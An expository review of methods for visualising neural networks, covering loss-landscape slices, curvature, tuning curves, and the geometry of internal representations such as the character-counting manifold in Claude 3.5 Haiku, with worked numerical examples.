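The size of the parameters affects how wide a valley looks. Suppose a model computes $u\,r(wx)$, where $r$ is ReLU, and the only training example pairs $x = 1$ with the output 1. The parameters $w = 1$, $u = 1$ fit it perfectly, and so does the rescaled version $w = 10$, $u = 0.1$. Adding 0.1 to $u$ raises the first model's output to 1.1, for a squared error of 0.01, and the second model's output to 2, for a squared error of 1. The second model seems to sit in a much narrower valley, although the two models originally gave the same output for every input.

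Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, showed a case where the width of the valleys in a loss plot mostly reflected the size of the weights. They trained a nine-layer image classifier with small batches of 128 images per update and with large batches of 8,192. In a plot along the line between the two trained models, the small-batch model sat in the wider valley. When they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, the large-batch model had the wider valley instead, even though small batches gave the lower test error both times.

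Their remedy, filter normalisation, rescales the random direction separately for each group of weights that feeds one unit, so that the group in the direction is as large as the same group in the model:

$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}\, \lVert \theta_{i,j} \rVert$$

Here $i$ is the layer, $j$ is the unit, and the double bars give the length of a list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the small example, a step of 0.1 now changes every parameter by 10 per cent, and both models get identical plots. With this scaling, the image classifiers that looked flatter also had lower test error. The plot still depends on the random draw, which *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) calls a significant limitation.

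Scaling doesn't help with another problem, which affects lines between two trained models. The earlier bump function has the same graph if we reorder its hidden units. Averaging the original and reordered parameters from the table gives

$$r(x-1) - 0.5\,r(x-0.5) - 0.5\,r(x-1.5)$$

At $x = 1$ this is −0.25, whereas the bump is 1. So a plot of the loss along the line between two perfect copies of the bump has a hill in the middle. *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) reviews many studies that connect two trained networks by a path along which the loss doesn't rise. Since such a path can be curved, a hill on the straight line doesn't prove that two models are far apart in any important sense.

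### Basins in language models

Chen and colleagues plotted slices for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B, three language models of about 8 billion parameters. They used test scores rather than the training loss, with four tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests. They inverted each score and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so that lower is better.

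For a random direction, a separate number was drawn for every parameter from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and all the numbers were multiplied by a scale $\alpha$. The resulting curves are basins, in which performance barely changes at small $\alpha$ and then worsens quickly. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 up to $\alpha = 0.0015$. The coding score fell from 0.88 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and 0 at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters hardly had one, while the basin of the 32-billion version was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion version.

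They also used gradients to search for the most damaging direction of the same length. Along it, every model lost all four abilities at the smallest step in the plot. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its maker's own fine-tuned version looked much like a random one. After ten training steps on harmful requests, the curve for refusals rose steeply, while the other three still had wide, flat bottoms.

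Chen and colleagues state with 99 per cent confidence that, at a distance of $\alpha = 0.01$, more than 90 per cent of random directions leave the refusal score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged. But in their table of raw scores, the refusal score is constant only up to 0.001, and elsewhere they give the width of the basin as 0.003. The shape of the basin is therefore better established than its width. The percentage is also compatible with the cliff, because random sampling would practically never hit the worst direction.

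The flat floor depends on the choice of score. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the only wrong answer 0.1. If a change to the parameters lowers 0.9 to 0.6, the model still picks the correct answer, so a score that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't change. When Chen and colleagues plotted a score based on probabilities, the curve was smooth, with no flat floor. They argue that the basin is more than a threshold effect, because inside it the models often worded their answers differently and still reached the right result. That is reasonable evidence that the ability is robust, but the sharp edges probably come largely from the right-or-wrong scoring.

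Models outside the basin can still work. For 7 billion parameters, a random change with $\alpha = 0.003$ has a length of about 251. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a working model from the same company, is 1,821 away from Qwen2.5-7B, and a random slice would never reach it.

### Why random slices look like bowls

The curvature of a function along a direction is the rate at which its slope changes. It is positive where the graph bends upwards like a bowl and negative where it bends downwards like a hilltop. For a smooth function of $n$ parameters, there are $n$ perpendicular directions with curvatures $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ that determine all the others. They are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of the function's second derivatives. Along any direction of length 1, the curvature is

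$$c_1^2 \lambda_1 + c_2^2 \lambda_2 + \dots + c_n^2 \lambda_n$$

where $c_i$ is the part of the direction that lies along the $i$th eigenvector. The squares add up to 1, so this is a weighted average. With two parameters and curvatures of 3 and −1, the direction halfway between has a curvature of $(3 - 1)/2 = 1$. A slice along it looks like a bowl, although the surface falls away on either side in another direction.

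For a random direction in a large space, each weight averages $1/n$, so the curvature is usually close to the plain average of all $n$. Suppose a model has a million parameters, ten curvatures are −100 and the other 999,990 are 0.01. The average is

$$\frac{10 \times (-100) + 999{,}990 \times 0.01}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.009$$

The standard deviation of the curvature across random directions is about 0.0004, so almost every random slice is a shallow bowl. To bend downwards, a slice would need about ten times the usual weight on the ten special directions, which has a probability of about 5 in $10^{17}$. Yet if the slope at the centre is zero, moving a distance of 0.1 along one of those ten directions lowers the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$, while moving the same distance in a typical random direction raises it by 0.000045. Someone who saw only random slices would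 conclude that training had reached the bottom of a valley.

Steep rises disappear in the same way. Among 7 billion parameters, one direction with a curvature of a million adds only about 0.00014 to the average curvature. A language model can therefore have both a wide basin in random directions and a cliff in the worst one. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about directions that lower the loss. These must exist, because further training can still improve the models, but a random direction is almost perpendicular to them.

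Power iteration finds the hidden directions by multiplying a random direction by the Hessian, rescaling the result to length 1 and repeating. In the example, each multiplication stretches the parts along the ten directions 10,000 times as much as the rest, so one step typically gives a direction with a curvature of about −99.9. Software can compute the product without storing the Hessian's $10^{12}$ entries. Real curvatures are less clearly separated, so *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) uses 50 steps for its models of images and text. It relies on the resulting numbers and describes its pictures of the loss surface as "qualitative and used only for illustration".

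Power iteration finds the curvature with the largest magnitude, positive or negative, so finding the most negative curvature may take another method. Power iteration also takes a lot of computation for large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that most studies of the largest curvature use networks of only about 10 million parameters, and proposes a substitute for language models that takes less computation. Other studies choose directions from the gradient. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), slices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along such directions show cliffs at similar positions before and after fine-tuning.

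*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) plots the loss of Qwen3-8B along 100 random directions and finds curves that bend sharply both up and down, so random slices of language models aren't always bowls. This could happen if a few huge positive and negative curvatures nearly cancel in the average, since small differences in how they are weighted would then decide the sign. Numerical error could also explain part of the bending. The paper estimates curvature along 8,000 directions by comparing the loss at three points 0.0001 apart and dividing by the square of that step, so an error of 0.001 in one outer loss value produces a false curvature of 100,000.

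### What a random slice can still show

Li and colleagues point out that if a slice bends downwards, the full surface does too, because at least one of the curvatures in the average must be negative. A slice that looks like a bowl can still hide negative curvatures, so they calculated the most negative and most positive curvatures of the full surface at each point of the plot. In the bowl-shaped regions of their image classifiers, the negative curvatures were very small, and for one network they were less than 1 per cent of the size of the positive ones over a large area. The hidden drops in the example are therefore possible, but these networks had nothing comparable. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard report that Hessians often have some negative curvatures, while most are close to zero and a few are large and positive.

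Random slices can't be used to follow the path of training, because the path is nearly perpendicular to them, so Li and colleagues used PCA for that instead. Random slices work better for comparing networks, if the scaling is the same for all of them. Li and colleagues compared image classifiers with and without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Both kinds had smooth slices with 20 layers. With 56 layers, the network with skip connections still had a smooth bowl, but the one without them had an irregular surface on which the downhill direction often didn't point towards the trained model. This matched what happened in training, where the 56-layer network without skip connections needed a smaller initial step size and a 156-layer version couldn't be trained at all.

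## How is a computation inside a network plotted, and how is the plot tested?

Slices and average curves show what a network returns for a given input, but not how it computes that output. To see the computation, researchers plot a unit's activation against some property of the input, or use PCA to plot many activations at once. A pattern in such a plot may have no influence on the output. To test whether it does, researchers usually intervene by changing the activations in a way the plot suggests and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

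### Tuning curves

To draw a tuning curve, we choose a property we can measure in every input, sort the inputs into bins by that property, average one unit's activation within each bin, and connect the averages with a line. Unlike a PDP, this method doesn't change the inputs, so if two properties usually occur together, a unit that depends on only one of them will seem to respond to both.

Neuroscientists draw the same kind of curve for animals. A place cell in a mouse's brain, for instance, is active when the mouse is in one particular part of its surroundings. The best-known examples in image classifiers are curve detectors, units that respond to curved edges with a particular orientation. Plotting such a unit's activation against the orientation of the edge gives a hump. The humps of different detectors overlap, and together they cover every orientation.

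The overlap matters because a single detector's activation can match two orientations. Suppose one detector's activation is 1 at 0 degrees and falls steadily to zero at 45 degrees on either side, while a second detector has the same curve centred on 45 degrees. An activation of 2/3 in the first could mean an orientation of 15 or −15 degrees. The second detector's activation is 1/3 at 15 degrees and 0 at −15 degrees, so the two activations together determine the orientation.

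Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes their tuning curves hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often plot dictionary features instead. They train a separate model that learns a long list of directions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and approximates each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + z_3 a_3 + \dots$$

The number $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. On any one input, most features have an activation of zero. A feature's tuning curve is computed the same way as a unit's.

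### Waves in a network that adds

Choosing a good horizontal axis can reveal an algorithm that is hard to see in the raw weights. In 2023, Neel Nanda and four co-authors studied a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) that had learned addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network's weights had no obvious structure. They then treated each learned quantity as a function of the input number and measured how strongly it contained waves of different frequencies. Nearly all of the strength was at a handful of frequencies, which appeared as tall spikes in an otherwise flat plot.

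The spikes suggested how the network adds. For a wave that completes $k$ cycles over the 113 numbers, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. From the sines and cosines of the two inputs, the network can compute a wave of their sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the correct answer. With one wave and $k = 1$, the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998, so they are hard to rule out. Adding the scores for several waves widens the gap, because a wrong answer that nearly fits one wave is usually far off on another. Nanda and co-authors tested this by deleting waves from the network's activations. The network failed when they deleted the few strong waves, but deleting all the others did not hurt its performance.

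Other networks solve the same task differently. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) describe one whose learned lists for the numbers form a circle when plotted with PCA. To find out how the network uses the circle, they fed a grid of points from that plane back into it and coloured each point by the network's answer. The plane divides into wedges with one answer each. The network computes the midpoint between its two inputs and returns the answer of the wedge that contains it.

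A clock face shows why this works. The midpoint of 1 and 5 and the midpoint of 2 and 4 both lie towards 3, and both pairs add up to 6. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies towards 9, and since 7 + 11 is also 6 on a clock, the wedge at 9 has the same answer as the wedge at 3. For opposite numbers, such as 12 and 6, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the wedges meet and the method fails.

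A network that arranges numbers in a circle could be multiplying waves or averaging positions, so the circle alone doesn't identify the algorithm. The coloured plane, a slice through activation space, is better evidence because it shows how the output depends on position. Kitouni and colleagues went further with a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei, whose lists for the number of protons formed a helix. They fitted an ideal helix to the points and changed its dimensions. Lengthening it shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the arcs in the predictions.

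### How a language model counts characters

Many texts in a language model's training data have lines of limited width. To continue one, the model has to predict a line break wherever the next word wouldn't fit. A person can see the margin, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't contain the tokens' lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their employer Anthropic, solves this problem.

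Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the task with two prompts whose lines hold at most 50 characters. Both prompts end partway through a line, with the words "also called". In the first, the line describes the element with atomic number 13 and has reached 42 characters, leaving 8. The word "aluminum" and the space before it take 9, so the model should break the line. In the second, the element has atomic number 50, and "tin" with its space takes only 4, so it fits. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, the width of the earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of the next word.

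Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. They then averaged each dictionary feature's activation at each character count, the number of characters since the last break. In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. As with curve detectors, the humps in these curves overlap, and usually two features are active at a time. For example, one feature is active at counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another at roughly 45 to 65. The humps get wider as the count increases.

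Dictionaries of other sizes produced very similar humps, so these curves aren't specific to one dictionary. But some features divide the counts more finely. Three of them responded to the same counts, from about 20 to 45, but responded differently to line width.

To see how the ten features fit together, Gurnee and colleagues averaged all the activations in the second layer for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. In the first three, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated twist. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold because the count alone determines the position along it, even though the curve bends through six dimensions. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's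 direction.

### A good straight-line fit to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues could also predict the count from the activations with an ordinary linear regression, which explained 98.5% of the variation in the count ($R^2 = 0.985$). Despite this close fit, the PCA plot shows that the model doesn't store the count as a position along a straight line.

A semicircle shows how both can be true. Suppose a network places the counts at equal intervals along half a circle, so that a count at angle $\theta$ between −90 and 90 degrees has the coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The best linear prediction of $\theta$ uses only $\sin\theta$, and in the limit of many counts its fit is

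$$R^2 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986$$

This is almost the same as the value for Haiku, even though a semicircle is curved. A high $R^2$ shows that a linear formula can predict the count from the activations, but the activations may lie along a curve.

The curve in this example can also help a network tell neighbouring counts apart. The 150 counts are evenly spaced along the semicircle, but along the straight direction the last two are about 95 times closer together than the middle two, so a little noise would make them impossible to tell apart. Spacing the counts evenly along a line would also solve this, but the highest counts would then need very large activations.

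### Comparing two counts by rotation

Haiku stores the width of the previous line in the activations at the line break that ends it, on a curve similar to the one for the current count. An attention head then compares the width with the count. A head computes one list of numbers from the current token and one from each earlier token, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. It takes information mainly from the tokens with the highest totals. Gurnee and colleagues plotted both curves before and after multiplying them by one head's weights. The weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

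For example, if the counts lie on a circle at 2 degrees per character, a head that rotates them forward by 5 characters gives count $i$ and width $k$ a score of $\cos(2(k - i - 5))$, with the angle in degrees. For a width of 50, the score is 0.64 at a count of 20, 0.995 at 42 and 1 at 45. For a width of 100, it reaches 1 at 95. The head therefore detects the end of the line at any width.

This wouldn't work if the network stored both numbers as positions on a straight line, because the head could then do little more than multiply them. A line with 45 characters and a width of 50 gives a product of 2,250, while a line with 30 characters and a width of 100 gives 3,000, even though it has room for 70 more. No threshold on the product separates nearly full lines from the rest.

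One head isn't precise enough by itself. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Two other heads in the same layer rotate the curve by different amounts, and the three outputs sum to an evenly spaced curve on which 5 and 17 are far apart. After finding the first head, the team predicted that there had to be others.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. When plotted together, pairs of these values form a grid, and a flat boundary separates the pairs where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues report a score of 0.91 for this boundary on real text, which means that if we pick one place where a line break belongs and one where it doesn't, the boundary ranks the first above the second 91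 per cent of the time.

Several heads together also produce the count. Five heads in the first layer each produce an output that is almost a straight ray, but the sum of their outputs is curved. Predicting the count from these five heads gives an $R^2$ of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers.

### Removing the count and replacing it

The plots show that Haiku's activations vary with the count, but the model might not use this variation to predict the next token. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues first took the activations at one early layer and set the part along the curve's main directions to zero. They compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Removing the curve's main directions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. This specificity matters because damage to almost any part of a network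 can make its predictions worse.

Their second test replaced the count with a different one. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of $c$, then changing the count from 42 to $c$ means computing

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

In the aluminium prompt, the word with its space and full stop takes ten characters. With a count of 30, the line has room for 20 more characters, so the model should write the word. With any count above 40, it should break the line. Gurnee and colleagues tried a range of counts at three neighbouring layers. Changing the activations in only the six main directions was enough to change where the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than removal because it shows that moving along the curve has the effect of changing the count.

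They also used their explanation to look for prompts that would confuse the model. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In lists of changes to computer code, these heads also attend to the marker "@@". When the team inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect. The pairs that disrupted the prediction most were mostly ones that occur in code, and the disruption was correlated with how much they diverted the heads' attention.

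Gurnee and colleagues caution that directions found with PCA may also carry other information, so removing them may test more than one thing. They consider this less likely here because the count is present at almost every token. They didn't study how the model estimates the width when earlier lines differ, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

The most serious limitation is that somebody has to think of a variable, such as character count, before they can average activations by it. The team began by fitting linear formulas and swapping activations, but made little progress because they were measuring the wrong quantities. For example, they hadn't separated the current count from the width of the line, and didn't expect to find the width only at line breaks. The dictionary features helped the team find the right quantities, but were confusing until they were tested on text with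 known widths. The team calls the result an existence proof rather than a general recipe, and covering a whole model this way would take far more work.

### The same curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's activations, but they can look for the same curve in models whose parameters are public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the plots, though not the interventions, on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The models include Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, and the Pythia family, which was made for research. Each range of accuracies in the table covers several models of the same family.

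| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | $R^2$ of linear fit (best layer) | Variation in first three PCA directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 (layer 11) | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% | 0.491 (layer 18) | 98.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 (layer 6) | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 (layer 5) | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 (layer 3) | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 (layer 6) | 78.8% |

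In most of these models, the counts lie in order along a smooth curve. The curve is less coherent in GPT-2, which rarely predicts the breaks. But a model that scores higher on one of the three measurements doesn't always score higher on the others. The count is slightly easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet Pythia-160m predicts far fewer breaks correctly. Gemma-3-4B has the highest percentage in the last column and the second-lowest $R^2$. This is possible because the last column describes only the averages for each count, and individual tokens may be widely scattered around them.

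In the open models, three directions hold about as much of the variation as six do in Haiku, and the count is easiest to read in later layers. Some of these differences may come from the data, since T-Tech used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used 28. In the first two PCA directions, the curves of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B make one full turn about every 155 characters, close to the 150-character range in the data. The period may therefore reflect that range rather than the models, especially since PCA can produce waves even from noise. Repeating the plot with 80-character lines would help settle this.

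### Training a model towards its plot

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B. In its fifth layer, they found an $R^2$ of 0.86 for the count, where T-Tech had found 0.79. Three directions held 96.8 per cent of the averages' variation. Removing these directions sharply increased the model's errors at every line width they tested, while removing three random directions had little or no effect, so the directions matter for line breaks in Llama too.

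They then asked whether a tidier curve would make the model better at the task. Their target was an ideal helix, which places count $v$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T},\; \frac{v}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of characters per turn. The original activations fitted this helix with an $R^2$ of 0.69. Todd and colleagues trained a small set of additional parameters to move the fifth layer's activations towards the helix, without ever telling the model where the line breaks belong. For comparison, they also trained a version on the correct line breaks in the ordinary way.

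| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to the ideal helix ($R^2$) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained towards the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |
| Trained on correct line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |

Training towards the helix nearly halved the error, which suggests that the curve is related to the task. But the version trained on line breaks became more accurate with hardly any change to its helix. When Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from either trained version into the original model, the error never fell below 12.9. Training must also have changed something that the three-dimensional plot doesn't show. Copying activations from later layers recovered much of the improvement.

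The result was similar for questions such as "Which month is four months after June?" Training the model's internal waves towards an ideal pattern raised its accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, but copying the improved waves into the original model raised it only to 37.3. Copying the 16 directions with the largest differences between the two models' activations recovered most of the gain.

These results don't contradict the replacement test in Haiku, because Gurnee and colleagues moved the count to a different value, while Todd and colleagues made an existing count more precise. Llama's original errors may have had a cause other than an imprecise count. When the model had seen only one to three earlier lines, ordinary training cut its average error from 32.9 to 6.8 characters. With so few lines, the main difficulty may be estimating the line width rather than counting characters.

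### Counts that don't form a clean curve

Character count might be an unusually tidy case. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked in two Gemma models and one Qwen model for similar curves for other ordered quantities: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the size of a number to the nearest power of ten.

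For bracket depth and table columns, a single PCA direction accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the averages. Reaching that level took two or three directions for indentation, one to four for table rows, and four or five for the size of numbers. The averages for numbers weren't in any clear order, although a linear formula could predict a number's size on new text with an $R^2$ of 0.54 to 0.69. Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when the token itself largely reveals the quantity, but they acknowledge that their classification rests on only four tasks. Character count fits this explanation poorly because it depends on every token since the last line break.

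The result for brackets is also weaker than it looks from the percentage. In one layer of the smaller Gemma model, the average for a depth of 0 points in its own direction, while the averages for depths of 2 to 10 are nearly identical. If one point is far from all the others, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation, however the others are arranged. So the percentage alone doesn't show that the depths lie in order along a line. On new text, formulas for bracket depth were correct only 53 to 57 per cent of the time, against about 9 per cent for guessing.

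Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranges the averages. For indentation, the most active head scored 0.80 in Qwen, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's heads kept the levels in order. For the size of numbers, Qwen's score was almost as high, but its heads scrambled the order. So a high score alone is poor evidence of a rotation like Haiku's.

Bassi and Tomar tested the main directions by replacing a token's values along them with those of a token from a different level. For indentation in the larger Gemma model, this reduced their formula's accuracy from 95 to 28 per cent, while replacing random directions barely changed it. The test shows where the information is, but not whether the model uses it, because it measures the formula's accuracy and not the model's own predictions. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge this. Testing whether the model uses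 the information would require the kind of experiment that Gurnee and colleagues ran on Haiku.

### Why circles and helices?

Researchers have found that language models represent months as a circle, years as a loop and character counts as a twisting curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace such shapes to how often words occur near each other. They observed that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, so January and February appear together about as often as June and July.

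A simplified example with four seasons shows how this produces a circle. We score each pair of words by how strongly they are associated, with 2 for a season and itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The average score is 1, and subtracting it leaves 1, 0 and −1. We then place the seasons a quarter turn apart on a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). If we multiply matching coordinates and add the results, we get 1 for a season and itself, 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. A model that learns positions to match these scores therefore puts the seasons on a circle, even though we never specify that the year is a cycle.

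Karkada and colleagues prove a general version for models that learn one list of numbers per word from such statistics. If the association depends only on distance, every PCA direction is a wave. When the association fades exponentially with distance, the wave with $k$ radians per unit of distance has an amplitude proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2 k^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance over which the association fades. Slow waves are therefore the largest. They fill the first PCA directions and form the circle, and the faster, smaller waves add ripples. For a sequence with two ends, such as years, the same argument gives an open loop. The predicted shapes closely match the lists that simple models learn from Wikipedia, and also the activations of large language models.

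Karkada and colleagues removed all associations among the months from the Wikipedia statistics. With 1,000 numbers per word, the months (except the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order, so the circle does not come only from those associations. Other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also associated with the time of year. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

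The proof covers lists that stay the same wherever a word occurs, while a language model's activations depend on the context. It also doesn't apply directly to character counts, because a count of 42 isn't a word that appears near other words. Gurnee and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on word statistics. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repels all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, so packing many distinguishable values into few dimensions can be enough to produce ripples.

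Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) explain the curves differently in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In their theory, a model's activations are sums of a few basic features, each with its own fixed direction. They argue that curves appear whenever the activations of these features are correlated, even if their directions are unrelated. Suppose three features have perpendicular directions. As a count increases, the first feature fades out while the second fades in, and then the second gives way to the third. The model's activations move from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and then to (0, 0, 1), along a bent path through three dimensions. Peng and colleagues report that small sets of features reproduce the curves for dates and colours.

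This is compatible with the word-statistics account, which explains why neighbouring values are active together. It is also close to the view of Gurnee and colleagues, who treat the ten features and the twisting curve as two descriptions of the same thing. But they prefer the curve for character counts because it makes the rotation much easier to understand. In the theory of Peng and colleagues, by contrast, the features are fundamental and the curve is a by-product.

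The two views lead to different expectations about the features' directions. In Haiku, neighbouring count features have similar directions, those further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further apart still are similar again. This pattern was fairly consistent across dictionary sizes. Peng and colleagues expect related directions to become less similar when a dictionary is large enough and is allowed to use enough features at once. In their dictionaries, the typical similarity between features for words starting with "a" and a given second letter fell from 0.144 to 0.008 as the dictionary grew from about 33,000 to 131,000 features. Those dictionaries describe models that summarise a whole text as one list of numbers, so the result doesn't show what would happen in Haiku. A direct test would be to take a model that counts characters, train dictionaries on it that allow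 more active features per token, and check whether the directions of the count features become perpendicular.

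## What does a two-dimensional picture of many dimensions get wrong?

In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. In $d$ dimensions, the limit is $d + 1$. One layer of a language model may have 4,096 dimensions, and large sets of points in such a space are often nearly equidistant. A flat plot of those points has to change most of the distances between them, and the projection method determines which ones change and how.

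### Too many equal distances

Suppose we pick random points at distance 1 from the centre in 4,096 dimensions. The squared distance between two such points $x$ and $y$ is $2 - 2\,x \cdot y$. The dot product averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, so nearly all distances lie between 1.37 and 1.46.

No plot can come close to this. If the smallest distance among 1,000 points in a plane is 1, the largest is at least 30. This is because discs of diameter 1 centered on the points don't overlap, and a region that holds all 1,000 discs must be at least $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6, across.

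Most points also get false neighbours. Suppose a method places the 1,000 points in a square, and we divide the square into 100 equal cells. At most 100 points can be alone in their cell, so at least 900 share a cell with another point, even though hardly any two points were closer than 1.37 in the original space. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) proves a general version of this for random points on a sphere, which holds for every way of placing the points in a plane.

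Distances between real activations can still be too similar to reproduce in two dimensions, even though the activations aren't random. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of projection methods, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, each of which a language model had turned into 768 numbers. Multidimensional scaling, which places points so that all their distances match the originals as well as possible, produced a fuzzy cloud without useful structure.

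Random projections fail in another way. In 1984 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that most projections of high-dimensional data look like a bell curve if most of the points are about equally far from the centre and lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Most two-dimensional projections of such data look like a round cloud, whatever structure the data have.

For example, suppose the data form two clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The points in each cluster have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two centres are 10 apart along one axis. A random direction typically has a component of about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, along that axis, so the centres are only about 0.3 apart in the projection and the clusters merge. PCA would find that axis easily, because the variance along it is 26, compared with 1 in every other direction. But PCA can also produce a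 clear pattern from data that have none.

### Waves from a random walk

Researchers often use PCA to plot a path, such as the parameters of a network at each step of training. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what such a plot looks like if every step is random.

Suppose a walk starts at zero and takes $n$ random steps of length 1 in a space with far more dimensions than steps. Random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two different steps is close to zero. The position $x_t$ is the sum of the first $t$ steps. The positions $x_s$ and $x_t$ therefore have as many steps in common as the smaller of $s$ and $t$:

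$$x_s \cdot x_t \approx \min(s, t)$$

The coordinates in a PCA plot depend only on these products, so almost every random walk gives the same picture. If $u_t$ is the path's coordinate along one PCA direction and $\lambda$ is the amount of variation in that direction, then

$$\sum_s \min(s,t)\, u_s = \lambda u_t + \text{constant}$$

where the constant comes from centring the data. If we take the difference between successive values of $t$, and then the difference between those differences, only $-u_t$ remains on the left:

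$$-u_t = \lambda\,(u_{t+1} - 2u_t + u_{t-1})$$

The bracket measures how the curve bends. The curve always bends back towards zero, in proportion to its height, which makes it a sine or cosine wave. It also has to be level at both ends, so the $k$th direction gives

$$u_t \propto \cos\frac{\pi k t}{n}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\,(1 - \cos(\pi k/n))} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the total variation is $n^2/6$, and the share of the $k$th direction is

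$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first direction accounts for 61 per cent of the variation, the second for 15 and the third for 7. The first two total 76 per cent, which the paper rounds to 80. Plotting the second coordinate against the first gives a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Someone who saw this smooth arc and the 76 per cent figure could easily conclude that the path follows a simple law.

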